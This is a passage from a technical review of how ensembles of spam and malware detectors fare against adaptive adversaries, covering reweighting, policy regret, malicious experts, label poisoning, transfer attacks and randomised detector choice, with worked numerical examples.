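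When the detectors differ in strength, the ensemble should use the stronger one less often, which is the opposite of accuracy weighting. The stronger detector catches more spam each time it is used, so it can be used less often and still catch the same share overall. If A catches 90% of the spam that doesn't evade it and B catches 60%, the ensemble should use A only 40% of the time. It then catches 36% of spam whichever detector the spammer evades. With probabilities proportional to the log-odds weights, it would use A 84% of the time and catch only 9% of the spam from a spammer who evaded A.

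These figures are low partly because the ensemble follows only one detector at a time. If it blocked every message that either detector flagged, it would catch at least 60% of spam against the same two tactics, but it would also raise more false alarms. An operator who accepts those false alarms can add the combined rule to the table as another row, and the theorem then covers it too.

Freund and Schapire's guarantee also covers only the average over time. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed that when both sides adjust their choices with multiplicative weights, play moves away from the equilibrium if it requires both sides to mix their options, as it does here. In the spam example, the two sides can chase each other much as in the earlier reweighting example.

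The long-run average can stay near 50% while detection is very poor at times. If the ensemble uses A 95% of the time just as all the spam evades A, 95% of it gets through. One remedy is to use the average of all past probabilities instead of the latest ones. Freund and Schapire proved that this average is close to the best fixed mix if the adversary has made the most damaging choice in every round.

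### How the adversary would have reacted to another choice

In this game, the spammer has the same tactics available whatever the ensemble does. Real adversaries learn from detectors, so an operator's choice now can change which attacks are possible later. Ordinary regret doesn't account for this. It compares the ensemble with another detector on the items the adversary actually sent, even though the adversary would probably have sent that detector different items.

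Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* as a better measure. Let xₜ be the detector that the operator uses on item t, and let the loss ℓₜ depend on every choice so far. The two measures, averaged over any random choices, are

ordinary regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ ℓₜ(y, …, y)

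The second formula compares the operator's loss with what it would have been if the operator had always used detector y and the adversary had reacted to that.

Arora and colleagues pointed out that a learner can keep ordinary regret low by making the alternatives look bad. For example, an operator might drive spammers into a blind spot that all its detectors share. Every detector then misses the spam, so ordinary regret stops growing, even if a different policy would never have led spammers there. Sethi and Kantardzic's advice to avoid driving adversaries towards items that look harmless makes sense for policy regret but not for ordinary regret.

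No learning algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, some adversary with unlimited memory makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In their setting, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose and is compared with the best single option used throughout.

The proof takes any detector that the algorithm has some probability p of using on the first item. If the algorithm uses it, the adversary gets every later item past all the detectors. Otherwise, no later item gets through. The algorithm's expected loss is about pT, while always using a different detector would have led to no loss. Yet ordinary regret is zero, because all the detectors perform the same on each item. Seeing the other detectors' results wouldn't help, since the algorithm chooses its first detector before any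 results arrive.

This adversary is far more powerful than any spammer. Against a weaker adversary, whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last m choices, the learner can limit policy regret by changing detectors less often. Arora and colleagues' method uses the same detector for a batch of more than m items and updates once per batch, so most of the results reflect how the adversary behaves once it has adjusted to that detector.

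The resulting guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Arora and colleagues apply their method to EXP3, a relative of Hedge that receives only the result of the option it chose. With five detectors, a million items and the best batch size, the regret bound is about 16 percentage points if the adversary remembers the last ten choices, and about 73 points if it remembers the last thousand.

In Freund and Schapire's game, low ordinary regret keeps the average loss close to the game's value, the lowest loss any fixed mix could guarantee, even if the adversary reacts in every round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) therefore goes too far in claiming that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive. Ordinary regret does become misleading when the operator's choices affect which attacks the adversary can make later.

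### A detector that the adversary controls

The adversary may also control one of the detectors, for instance by hacking a company that supplies a blocklist. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses an ensemble of two detectors with equal starting weights. One detector is honest and has a fixed accuracy. The adversary controls the other and knows every item's true label. The ensemble takes a weighted average of the two verdicts, and multiplies a detector's weight by a constant whenever that detector is wrong.

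If the adversary must plan all the verdicts in advance, always lying is close to the best strategy over a long stream, but it does very little damage. Suppose the honest detector is right 80% of the time and every error halves a detector's weight. Over 10,000 items, the honest detector makes about 2,000 errors. By Etesami and colleagues' formula, the constant liar adds only about 1.3 more, because it loses nearly all its weight within a few items. Etesami and colleagues still concluded that multiplicative weights are not robust, because such a naive attack does almost as much damage as the best planned one.

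An adversary who can react to the honest detector's record does much more harm. In the same example, the adversary could give correct verdicts until the honest detector makes an error, which doubles the dishonest detector's relative weight. It could then lie until the honest detector is right, and repeat the cycle. Each cycle takes about six items and adds a sixth of an error on average. Over 10,000 items, this adds about 267 errors, raising the total 13% above what the honest detector makes alone. Etesami and colleagues showed how to compute the best strategy of this kind in time that grows with the cube of the number of items.

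The ensemble is vulnerable here because it changes the weights so much after each error. With the learning rate that minimises Hedge's bound, about 0.024, the same strategy adds only about 9 errors, and no strategy can add more than 59. Bayraktar (2020) similarly concluded in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* that the classical algorithm cannot resist a malicious expert, but an adaptive version does as well as possible in the long run.

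### Senders who respond to each filter

Research on *online strategic classification* studies people who change their features after seeing the current classifier. Honest people do this too. Loan applicants may open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores, and a legitimate company may rewrite its newsletter to get past a spam filter. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) assumes that each person can switch to any of at most Δ alternatives, and that the learner sees only the features after the switch. It measures *Stackelberg regret*, which compares the learner's errors with those the best fixed classifier would have made if everyone had responded to it. This is similar to policy regret, except that people react only to the current classifier.

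The two kinds of regret can conflict. Chen, Liu and Podimata proved in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) that in some cases any sequence of classifiers with low ordinary regret has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to T, and vice versa.

A majority vote can fail completely in this setting. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, translated to email, ten filters each accept only one format, and each accepts a different one. A legitimate sender uses none of these formats but can switch to any of them. Each filter alone would make no errors, because the sender would switch to the format it accepts. But only one filter in ten accepts any given format, so a majority vote blocks every message and the sender has no reason to switch. Reweighting can't fix this, since every filter would have been right on its own.

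Ahmadi and colleagues' remedy is to accept an item when filters with at least 1/(Δ+2) of the total weight accept it. After wrongly blocking an item, the learner reduces the weight of only those filters that would have blocked all of the sender's alternatives too. If the best of K filters makes m errors, this method makes at most

e × (Δ+2) × (ln K + m)

errors. With ten filters, ten alternatives and m = 100, the limit is about 3,300. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ × m, or 1,000 in this case. The low threshold also suits a security filter badly, since it lets a message through when filters with a twelfth of the weight approve it.

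Choosing a classifier at random helps only if people see which one the learner has drawn before they respond. The average regret per item then shrinks towards zero, whereas regret still grows in proportion to T if people know only the probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that revealing the draw lets the learner and the people being classified cooperate against the adversary, who decides which people arrive. The benefit is likely to be smaller for a filter meant mainly to stop dishonest senders.

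Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) improved the guarantee in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. For K classifiers, regret grows no faster than √(T ln K) even if the adversary adapts, which is the same rate as when nobody changes their features. The best earlier rate for large K was roughly T^(3/4). They also proved the first lower bound that covers randomised methods. When one classifier in the set is perfect and the stream is long enough, random choice cannot always avoid the dependence on Δ.

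The methods behind these results would be hard to use in a spam filter. When there is a perfect classifier, Hutton and colleagues' algorithm sometimes accepts everything, so that people have no reason to change their features and the learner sees the original ones. With five classifiers and 10,000 items, it would do this for about 127 items. That would probably be too risky for a malware scanner, and a spammer who had already rewritten a campaign would be unlikely to restore the original text for one unfiltered message.

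The learner also needs a complete list of the changes people can make. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without such a list, the worst-case number of errors grows in proportion to the number of classifiers rather than its logarithm. Experts may be able to list the ways to change a credit record, but spammers keep inventing new ways to change a message.

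## Can the adversary corrupt the labels that set the weights?

The guarantees for Hedge and similar rules assume that every item receives its true label. In practice, spam labels often come from users and malware labels from other scanners, and an adversary can influence both. Spammers have used large numbers of hijacked accounts to report spam as legitimate mail. The weights can also be wrong without false reports, because spam that gets past a filter often gets no label.

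### Evasions that nobody reports

A detector's measured accuracy depends on which items get labels. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how this affected Google, whose mail filter relied heavily on users' reports. Users reported only the filter's errors, and many rarely or never reported anything, so Google had to decide which unreported messages to treat as correctly classified. If fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail.

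The five-detector example shows what this can do to the weights. Suppose the operator counts every blocked message as spam, and every delivered message as legitimate unless the recipient reports it. The adversary evades the 95% detector, so the ensemble catches only 29.4% of spam, and recipients report 10% of the spam that reaches them. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the operator gets these figures:

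| Detector | True accuracy during the attack | Measured accuracy | Correct weight | Weight from measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (evaded) | 47.5% | 80.8% | 0 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 80% | 65.7% | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 75% | 65.4% | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| Each 70% | 70% | 65.2% | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Of every 1,000 spam messages, 635 reach an inbox and go unreported, so they are labeled legitimate. The ensemble therefore scores the evaded detector as correct for missing all 635, and scores any other detector as wrong each time it flags one.

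The evaded detector therefore keeps the largest weight. With the new weights, the ensemble makes the same decisions as before, so reweighting again on similar mail changes nothing. The ensemble appears 96.5% accurate, but its true accuracy is 62.7%. Recipients would have to report about 15% of the delivered spam before the new weights changed any decision. If they reported 30%, one update would turn the ensemble into an equal vote and raise its detection rate to 71.8%.

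### Errors that users never see

Users can see the spam that a filter misses, but according to Taylor and colleagues, many rarely open the folder that holds the legitimate mail it blocks. Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, studied learners that receive labels only for items they classified one way, such as the messages a filter delivers. One-sided feedback can severely impair a perceptron, which changes its weights only after an error. Each missed spam raises the weights of the detectors that fired on it, but the filter never receives labels for the false alarms that should lower them again.

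Earlier researchers called this problem "apple tasting", since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. Their solution changes the learner so that it sometimes accepts an item it would otherwise reject, to find out its label. For a spam filter, this means delivering some suspected spam on purpose. Sculley found that this method may use more labels than necessary. Learners that also update on correct but narrow decisions could do better without modification.

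### Labels that arrive late

Experts label malware slowly, so researchers often use commercial scanners' verdicts as labels instead. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which scanners detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. An operator who used verdicts from the first day as labels would count about a third of that malware as harmless, and a detector that missed the same third would appear to catch everything.

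Miller and colleagues measured how the timing of labels affects a malware detector's apparent accuracy, using 1.1 million files submitted between 2012 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. They retrained the detector every week and tested it on the following week's files. When trained with only the labels available at the time, it caught 72% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. With labels from scans made months later, it appeared to catch 91%. Researchers commonly trained on such later labels, so their published detection rates were probably too high.

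At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate was 76% with the labels available at the time. It rose to 80% when the correct label arrived four weeks after each file, and to 84% when it arrived after one week. Miller and colleagues treated the last two figures as upper limits, since malware can remain undetected for much longer. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) gives delays of ten days to more than two years. In its simulation, a drift detector greatly improved malware detection when labels arrived at once, but reduced it when they were late. By the time the system detected the drift and retrained, the labels described malware already out of date.

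Using scanners to label malware also makes the evidence circular. Miller and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it, so a scanner's false alarm made the file more likely to count as malicious. An ensemble that scores its detectors against their combined verdict has the same problem, because if an adversary gets past most of the detectors, those that still catch the malware appear to be raising false alarms.

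### False "not spam" votes

Spammers also create false labels on purpose. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where users could mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Spammers used automated programs to control many hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The provider's filter learned from these false labels, so the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer.

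A spammer may not need many false votes, because genuine reports are rare. Suppose a server sends spam to 10,000 people, 2% of whom report it, and to 1,000 hijacked accounts that all vote "not spam". The votes are 1,000 to 200 in the server's favour. A blocklist that correctly listed the server would seem to have raised a false alarm, so the ensemble would give that blocklist less weight.

Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts by similar behaviour and identified 1.1 million that were potentially compromised. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were built to find hijacked accounts that send spam, and it wrongly flagged 0.17% of accounts. At that rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. That may be acceptable if the provider only ignores those accounts' votes, but not if it closes the accounts.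 The number of hijacked accounts doesn't show how much more spam reached people's inboxes.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported that between late November 2017 and early 2018, attackers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter with false "not spam" reports. He gave no figures for how far they succeeded. Attackers also report legitimate content as abusive to harm a competitor or take revenge.

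Honest users make errors too. If a share e of all labels is wrong at random, a detector of accuracy p has a measured accuracy of

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With e at 10%, the 95% detector's measured accuracy is 86% and the 80% detector's is 74%. The weights shrink but keep their order, and an operator who knows e can recover the true accuracies. Real labeling errors are less evenly spread. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) notes that users often disagree about messages that could reasonably be either spam or legitimate mail. These disagreements affect some detectors, such as one that looks for phrases common in newsletters, much more than others.

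*Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) found that wrong labels could harm or even break some of the best filters of the time. Their changes to the filters worked against random errors but much less well against the errors that real users make. Errors from spammers who choose which messages to mislabel are likely to be even harder to correct for, since spammers can pick the messages that do the most damage.

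### Poisoning with correct labels

An adversary can corrupt the training data even when every label is correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) with SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Their simulated attacker sent spam containing many ordinary words. The filter's users correctly labelled these messages as spam, so the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam.

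An adversary who controlled 1% of the training mail could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. This took 101 added messages in a training set of 10,000. But each was extremely long, and together they contained about three times as many words as all the other mail, so an operator could probably have noticed them.

An attacker who wanted to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, could use fewer words. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to a set of 5,000 and found that guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time, though they tested only 20 target messages.

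In an ensemble, reweighting would respond to the damage by lowering the poisoned detector's weight. Suppose the 95% detector in the example is a text classifier that still catches 95% of spam but now flags 36% of legitimate mail. Its accuracy falls to 79.5% and its log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 1.36. Spam that mainly the text classifier catches is then more likely to get through. If users never check their spam folders, the operator may not learn about the false alarms.

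One of two defences that Nelson and colleagues tried measures how each new message affects the filter's classifications of a small set of known mail, and discards messages that do too much harm. It identified every message from the ordinary-word attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 normal spam messages. But it could not recognise attacks aimed at one particular message, because the harm appears only when the targeted message arrives.

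The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds to the training data. It stopped the filter from marking legitimate mail as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail.

### Agreement between detectors

An operator who can't get reliable labels could check whether the detectors still agree with one another. In *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009) tried this on spam blogs, which copy text from other sites and add advertisements or links. They trained five classifiers on 1,400 blogs from 2005, using different features such as the text, outgoing links and HTML tags, and tested them on 1,500 blogs from 2006.

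After every 100 blogs, they measured how often each pair of classifiers assigned the same label. A pair counted as weak if its agreement had fallen below 95% of its original level. They then retrained one or more of the classifiers on either the ensemble's predicted labels or the true labels.

| Classifiers retrained | Accuracy with ensemble's labels | Retrainings | Accuracy with true labels | Retrainings |
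|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| The one in the most weak pairs | 94.9% | 6.8 | 95.1% | 7 |
| All those in weak pairs | 95.0% | 17.6 | 95.9% | 14.75 |
| All five, every time | 95.1% | 65 | 96.4% | 65 |

The retraining figures are averages over five runs, each with the 2006 blogs in a different random order. Retraining only the weakest classifier on the ensemble's own labels gave most of the benefit of always retraining all five on those labels, with about a tenth of the retraining. True labels helped more when the researchers retrained more classifiers.

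The experiment is weak evidence about deliberate evasion, because the spammers were almost certainly not targeting this ensemble. The two sets of blogs also came from different sources. The 2005 blogs came from a search engine that had already filtered out some spam, and were probably harder to classify. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning about the new source rather than new tactics.

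Chinavle and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers can agree and still be wrong, but they expected this to be less likely in a larger and more varied ensemble, since a spammer would probably not change every feature at once. A drop in agreement does reveal an attack on a single detector. In the five-detector example, the 95% and 80% detectors normally agree on 77% of items. If the adversary evades the 95% detector, agreement falls to 48.5%.

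However, agreement rises if the adversary finds a blind spot that all five detectors share. The ensemble then misses every harmful item, but the 95% and 80% detectors agree on all of those items and on 88.5% of items overall, so a check for falling agreement does not detect the failure.

The check can also flag the wrong detector. Suppose one trick evades the 95%, 80% and 75% detectors. These three agree on every harmful item, so each is in only two weak pairs, while each of the two 70% detectors is in three. An operator following the rule would pick one of the 70% detectors, which still work, and retrain it on the ensemble's labels, which mark the spam as legitimate.

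Malware researchers have observed a similar problem, which they call *self-poisoning*, in detectors that retrain on their own wrong labels. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, combines five models in a weighted vote and retrains them on the labels the vote produces. *MORPH* (2024) reports a test in which such updates lowered the ensemble's F1 score by 2.65%. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes an earlier study in which DroidEvolver's performance suddenly collapsed once the test data contained a realistic proportion of harmless apps. An improved version still deteriorated quickly without outside labels.

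Alam and colleagues' method accepts a detector's verdict as a label only if the detector is confident enough. It uses separate confidence limits for malware and harmless apps, since malware changes more. It outperformed competing methods on five datasets. *LFreeDA* (2025) instead avoids repeated training on a model's own verdicts, because errors can spread quickly when the data change a lot. Both methods are mainly designed for drift. Alam and colleagues assume that malware changes gradually, but an adversary can change it suddenly, and the detector may confidently call a successful evasion harmless.

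### Checking a random sample

To measure accuracy without relying on reports, an operator can have trusted people label a random sample of all messages, both blocked and delivered. A sample of 100 messages would be enough to reveal the attack in the first example. The evaded detector's measured accuracy would be about 47.5% instead of 80.8%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Telling an 80% detector from a 75% one takes a larger sample, about 550 messages for the difference to equal two standard errors.

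The sample must be larger if harmful items are rare. When one delivered message in 100 is spam, checking 1,000 delivered messages finds only about ten. The operator can check suspicious messages more often and correct for this in the calculation:

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × (sum of 1/qᵢ over the checked messages that the detector classified correctly)

Here N is the total number of messages and qᵢ is the probability of checking message i. Every message needs some chance of being checked, including those that no detector flags, because successful evasions are among them.

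Trusted labellers can also improve the detectors themselves. Miller and colleagues simulated experts who reviewed an average of 80 files a day, which raised the detection rate from 72% to 89% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Ten reviews a day raised it to 77%. In these simulations, the experts' labels matched those from later scans. When the experts missed 10% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, 80 reviews a day still gave a detection rate of 82%. Those errors were random, but a dishonest reviewer could choose which files to mislabel.

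The experts reviewed about 7% of the dataset's roughly 1,200 files a day. A large antivirus company received more than 300,000 files a day at the time, so reviewing the same share would have meant about 20,000 reviews a day. The experts saw only files that no scanner had flagged, starting with those the detector scored as most suspicious. Choosing files this way improved detection by 17 percentage points more than choosing those closest to the detector's threshold. But it can't replace a random sample, because malware that looks completely harmless would never reach an expert, and the system labelled unflagged files as harmless unless an expert reviewed them.

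### Limiting the effect of new labels

Bursztein recommended limiting how many examples each user can add to the training data. This stops a few accounts from dominating the data, but is less useful against a spammer with a million accounts. He also advised operators to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and to test it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content before using it. The fixed set can show that a classifier has become worse at catching old attacks, but not that it misses a new one.

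An operator can also limit how much a detector's weight can change in each update. In the five-detector example, suppose false labels make the 95% detector look worthless for one day. Without a limit, its weight falls to zero and the ensemble's detection rate on ordinary spam drops from 96.0% to 85.6%. If the weight can fall by at most 0.5 a day, the detection rate drops only to 95.3%.

The same limit slows the response to a real evasion. If the adversary gets past the 95% detector and the labels are correct, an unlimited update raises the detection rate from 29.4% to 85.6% at once. With the limit, the rate rises to 54.6% after one day, 64.4% after two, 71.8% after four and 85.6% after six. An operator with a trusted random sample could allow larger changes when the sample confirms them, and keep the limit for changes supported only by users' reports.

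## Do more, more varied or randomly chosen detectors make evasion harder?

An adversary has to evade every detector in an ensemble, as the designers argue, only if the ensemble blocks an item whenever at least one detector flags it, and this rule causes many false alarms. Adding detectors helps against an adversary who has prepared for only one or two of them. It helps much less if one trick works on several detectors, or if the adversary designs the trick against the whole ensemble.

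### How many detectors the adversary has to beat

The answer depends on the rule for combining the detectors. The table shows five rules applied to the detectors from the earlier example, which are right 95, 80, 75, 70 and 70% of the time on both harmful and harmless items.

| The ensemble blocks an item if | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate if the adversary evades the 95% detector | False-alarm rate |
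|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 99.98% | 99.6% | 72.1% |
| At least two fire | 99.3% | 94.3% | 30.4% |
| At least three fire (majority) | 93.2% | 71.8% | 6.8% |
| The log-odds weighted vote passes half | 96.0% | 29.4% | 4.0% |
| All five fire | 27.9% | 0% | 0.02% |

The evasion barely affects the any-fires rule, but the rule blocks 72% of legitimate mail, which makes the filter unusable. The rule suits detectors that rarely raise false alarms. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) gives the example of Snort, an open-source program that checks network traffic for signs of known attacks and raises an alarm if any one of its tests fires.

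The comparison is fairer when both rules have the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that five equally good, independent detectors score each item, and that the scores of harmless and harmful items follow two bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart. With thresholds halfway between the curves, each detector is right 89.4% of the time, and a majority vote has a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the any-fires rule to match that rate, each detector's false-alarm rate must fall from 10.6% to 0.2%, and each detector then catches only 35% of harmful items.

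| Detectors the adversary evades | Detection rate, majority vote | Detection rate, any detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 35.3% |

The majority vote is better against an adversary who can evade at most one detector, and the any-fires rule is better against one who can evade three or more. Log-odds weights would give the same results as the majority vote here, because the detectors are equally accurate and so get equal weights.

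### Adding tests to a spam filter

Biggio and colleagues checked whether SpamAssassin becomes harder to evade as it gains tests. They divided 619 tests into six groups and added one group at a time, without changing the existing weights or the threshold. Their simulated spammer gained 1 or 5 points for each message that got through, and lost one point for every point by which its changes lowered the message's score. Each new group caught most of the spam tailored to the older tests. Once the spammer had adapted to the new tests too, adapting gave it a smaller advantage than before, because there were more messages for which disguise would lose more points than it could gain.

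The fixed threshold explains part of this. New tests add points to spam, and the spammer must remove every extra point to get back below the threshold. The new tests can also add points to legitimate mail, but the filter's overall result generally improved, even though a false alarm counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam.

The experiment used Dalvi and colleagues' game, which assumes that both sides have perfect knowledge and act to maximise an expected gain. Biggio and colleagues themselves called these assumptions "rather unrealistic". As in their later work on even weights, they altered the test results directly instead of writing new spam.

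In another experiment, they compared a single support vector machine that weighed all the tests with any-fires ensembles that used nearly the same tests. Each ensemble combined the text classifier with two or ten support vector machines, each with its own share of the remaining tests. If the spammer could change the result of one test, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam and the ensembles missed 35 to 45%. But the ensembles also raised more false alarms. When nobody attacked, they did two to three times worse than the single classifier on a score that counted a false alarm as 100 times as bad as a missed spam. Some of their resistance to evasion probably came from accepting those extra false alarms.

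### When one trick fools several detectors

The calculations above assume that evading one detector leaves the others unaffected. But an attack made for one model often works on another, which researchers call *transfer*. Suppose an attack made for one of the five equal detectors also has a 50% chance of evading each of the others. The any-fires rule then catches 54.0% of harmful items instead of 82.5%, and the majority vote catches 23.8% instead of 94.2%.

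Detectors can share a blind spot because they examine the same part of an item or learned from the same examples. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) attribute blind spots partly to the limited range of the training data. A second detector trained on the same data may therefore have the same blind spot.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one against adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. In one test, they combined three published detectors of such images and rejected an image if any detector fired. Their attacker knew every detail of the system and searched for a small change that would fool the classifier and all three detectors at once. The size of the change rose from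 0.11 without the detectors to 0.18 with them, and people still could not see it. Size here is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues also measured how often images made to evade one detector evaded another. One detector missed 92 to 96% of the images made to evade either of the others, so it added little protection. The other two missed 43% and 51% of the images made to evade each other. An attacker who targets all the detectors together can do better than these rates.

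Later work has been more hopeful about large ensembles. *ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three defences are unlikely to work against every attack, but argues that many varied ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which ensembles of ten image classifiers resisted two standard attacks better than single classifiers did. One of those attacks was the fast gradient sign method, which He and colleagues had warned can fail where slower attacks succeed.

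*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for variety. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same data but may use different logic. The paper proves that if the models fail independently on an attacked item, the probability that a majority vote fails falls exponentially with the number of models. It derives similar bounds for correlated failures.

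The benefit of adding models depends on how often the attack fools each one. If it fools each one 30% of the time, a majority vote of five fails 16% of the time and a vote of 25 fails 2% of the time. If it fools each one 60% of the time, adding models raises the failure rate, from 68% with five to 85% with 25. These figures assume that the models fail independently, and the argument for that assumption starts from an attack on the single best model. An adversary who attacks the whole ensemble looks for items on which the models fail together.

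### Disagreement as a warning

An attack that evades only some detectors makes them disagree, which can alert the operator. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues describe Smutz and Stavrou's 2016 method for malware detectors, in which the ensemble returns "uncertain" when too few members agree. Unlike Chinavle and colleagues' check on spam blogs, this method evaluates each item separately.

Suppose the ensemble of five unequal detectors answers "uncertain" whenever the detectors split three to two. If the adversary evades the 95% detector, 65% of harmful items are marked uncertain and only 6% pass as harmless, compared with 28% under a plain majority vote. But 30% of ordinary harmless items are also marked uncertain, and someone has to decide what to do with them. If one trick evades the 95%, 80% and 75% detectors, 51% of harmful items pass as harmless because at least four of the five detectors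 label them harmless.

An adversary who knows about the check can also look for changes that make the answers agree. He et al. tested this against feature squeezing, a defence that runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence. He et al. searched for changes that gave nearly the same wrong answer on every copy, and succeeded on every image they tried. On handwritten digits, the changes were only 23% larger than those needed to fool the classifier on the reduced-colour copy alone.

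They also attacked an ensemble that combined a general digit classifier with specialists in commonly confused digits. They again succeeded on every image, and all the relevant classifiers agreed on the wrong answer. The changes had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, so the ensemble made the attack harder, but they were still small.

### Keeping the adversary guessing

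An operator can also leave the adversary unsure which detectors or weights will be used on an item. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) illustrates this with two filters. Getting a message through is worth 5 points to a spammer, but evading filter A takes away 3 points, and evading both A and B takes away 6. A spammer who knows that the operator uses A can evade it and come out 2 points ahead. If the operator is equally likely to use either filter, a spammer who evades only A would lose 3 points for an expected return of 2.5, so it is better to leave the message unchanged. The uncertainty stops helping once the message is worth enough. At 7 points, the spammer's best choice is to evade both filters.

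Biggio and colleagues then trained 100 sets of SpamAssassin weights, each on a random sample of 1,000 emails. The filter used one of these sets, and the spammer could change the result of any test but incurred a penalty for doing so.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.97% |
| Adapts, knowing which set the filter uses | 19.55% |
| Adapts, knowing all 100 sets but not which one the filter uses | 11.21% |

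Hiding the choice prevented over 40% of the misses that a fully informed spammer could cause. The new weights had an average false-alarm rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.15% for SpamAssassin's defaults. The experiment allowed the spammer only one move and used a model that Biggio and colleagues called unrealistic a year later.

Random weights offer less protection against a spammer who can keep trying. If the operator chooses one set of weights and keeps it, the spammer can send test messages to work out which set it is. If the operator draws new weights for every message, the spammer can resend the same message. A message that 20% of the sets miss has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting through at least once in ten attempts. This matters less to a spammer who mails a million people and cares about the average, but an attacker trying to get malware onto a single computer may need only one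 message to get through.

### What stronger tests of random choice found

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) re-evaluated a defence that picks one of two image classifiers at random for each image. In the usual test, the pair classified 61.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 45.7% for a single model trained on attacked images. The attack in that test was designed to increase the two models' average error. It could produce a change that fooled neither model, even when a change aimed at one of them would have worked. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack targeted the models one at a time and kept a change only if it did not raise the pair's average accuracy. This reduced the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the single model.

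They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each model resisted about 87% of the attacks made for another. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy in the usual test but 14.9% under the new attack, which means that on average about two and a half of the three models misclassified each attacked image. So the fact that attacks made for one model rarely work on another is poor evidence that an adversary can't fool them together.

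In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when a random choice between two models helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the models' error rates under attack. Let r be the share of items on which the adversary can fool either model, but can't fool both with the same change. If the ensemble uses each model half the time,

error rate under attack = (e₁ + e₂ − r)/2

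This is lower than the better model's error rate only if r is greater than the difference between e₁ and e₂. Otherwise the operator should always use the better model. If both models have an error rate of 60% and r is 50%, random choice reduces the error rate to 35%. If r is only 10%, the error rate is 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that transfer makes a large r very hard to achieve. In the pair they re-evaluated, the adversary could always fool the second model, so using it at all weakened the ensemble.

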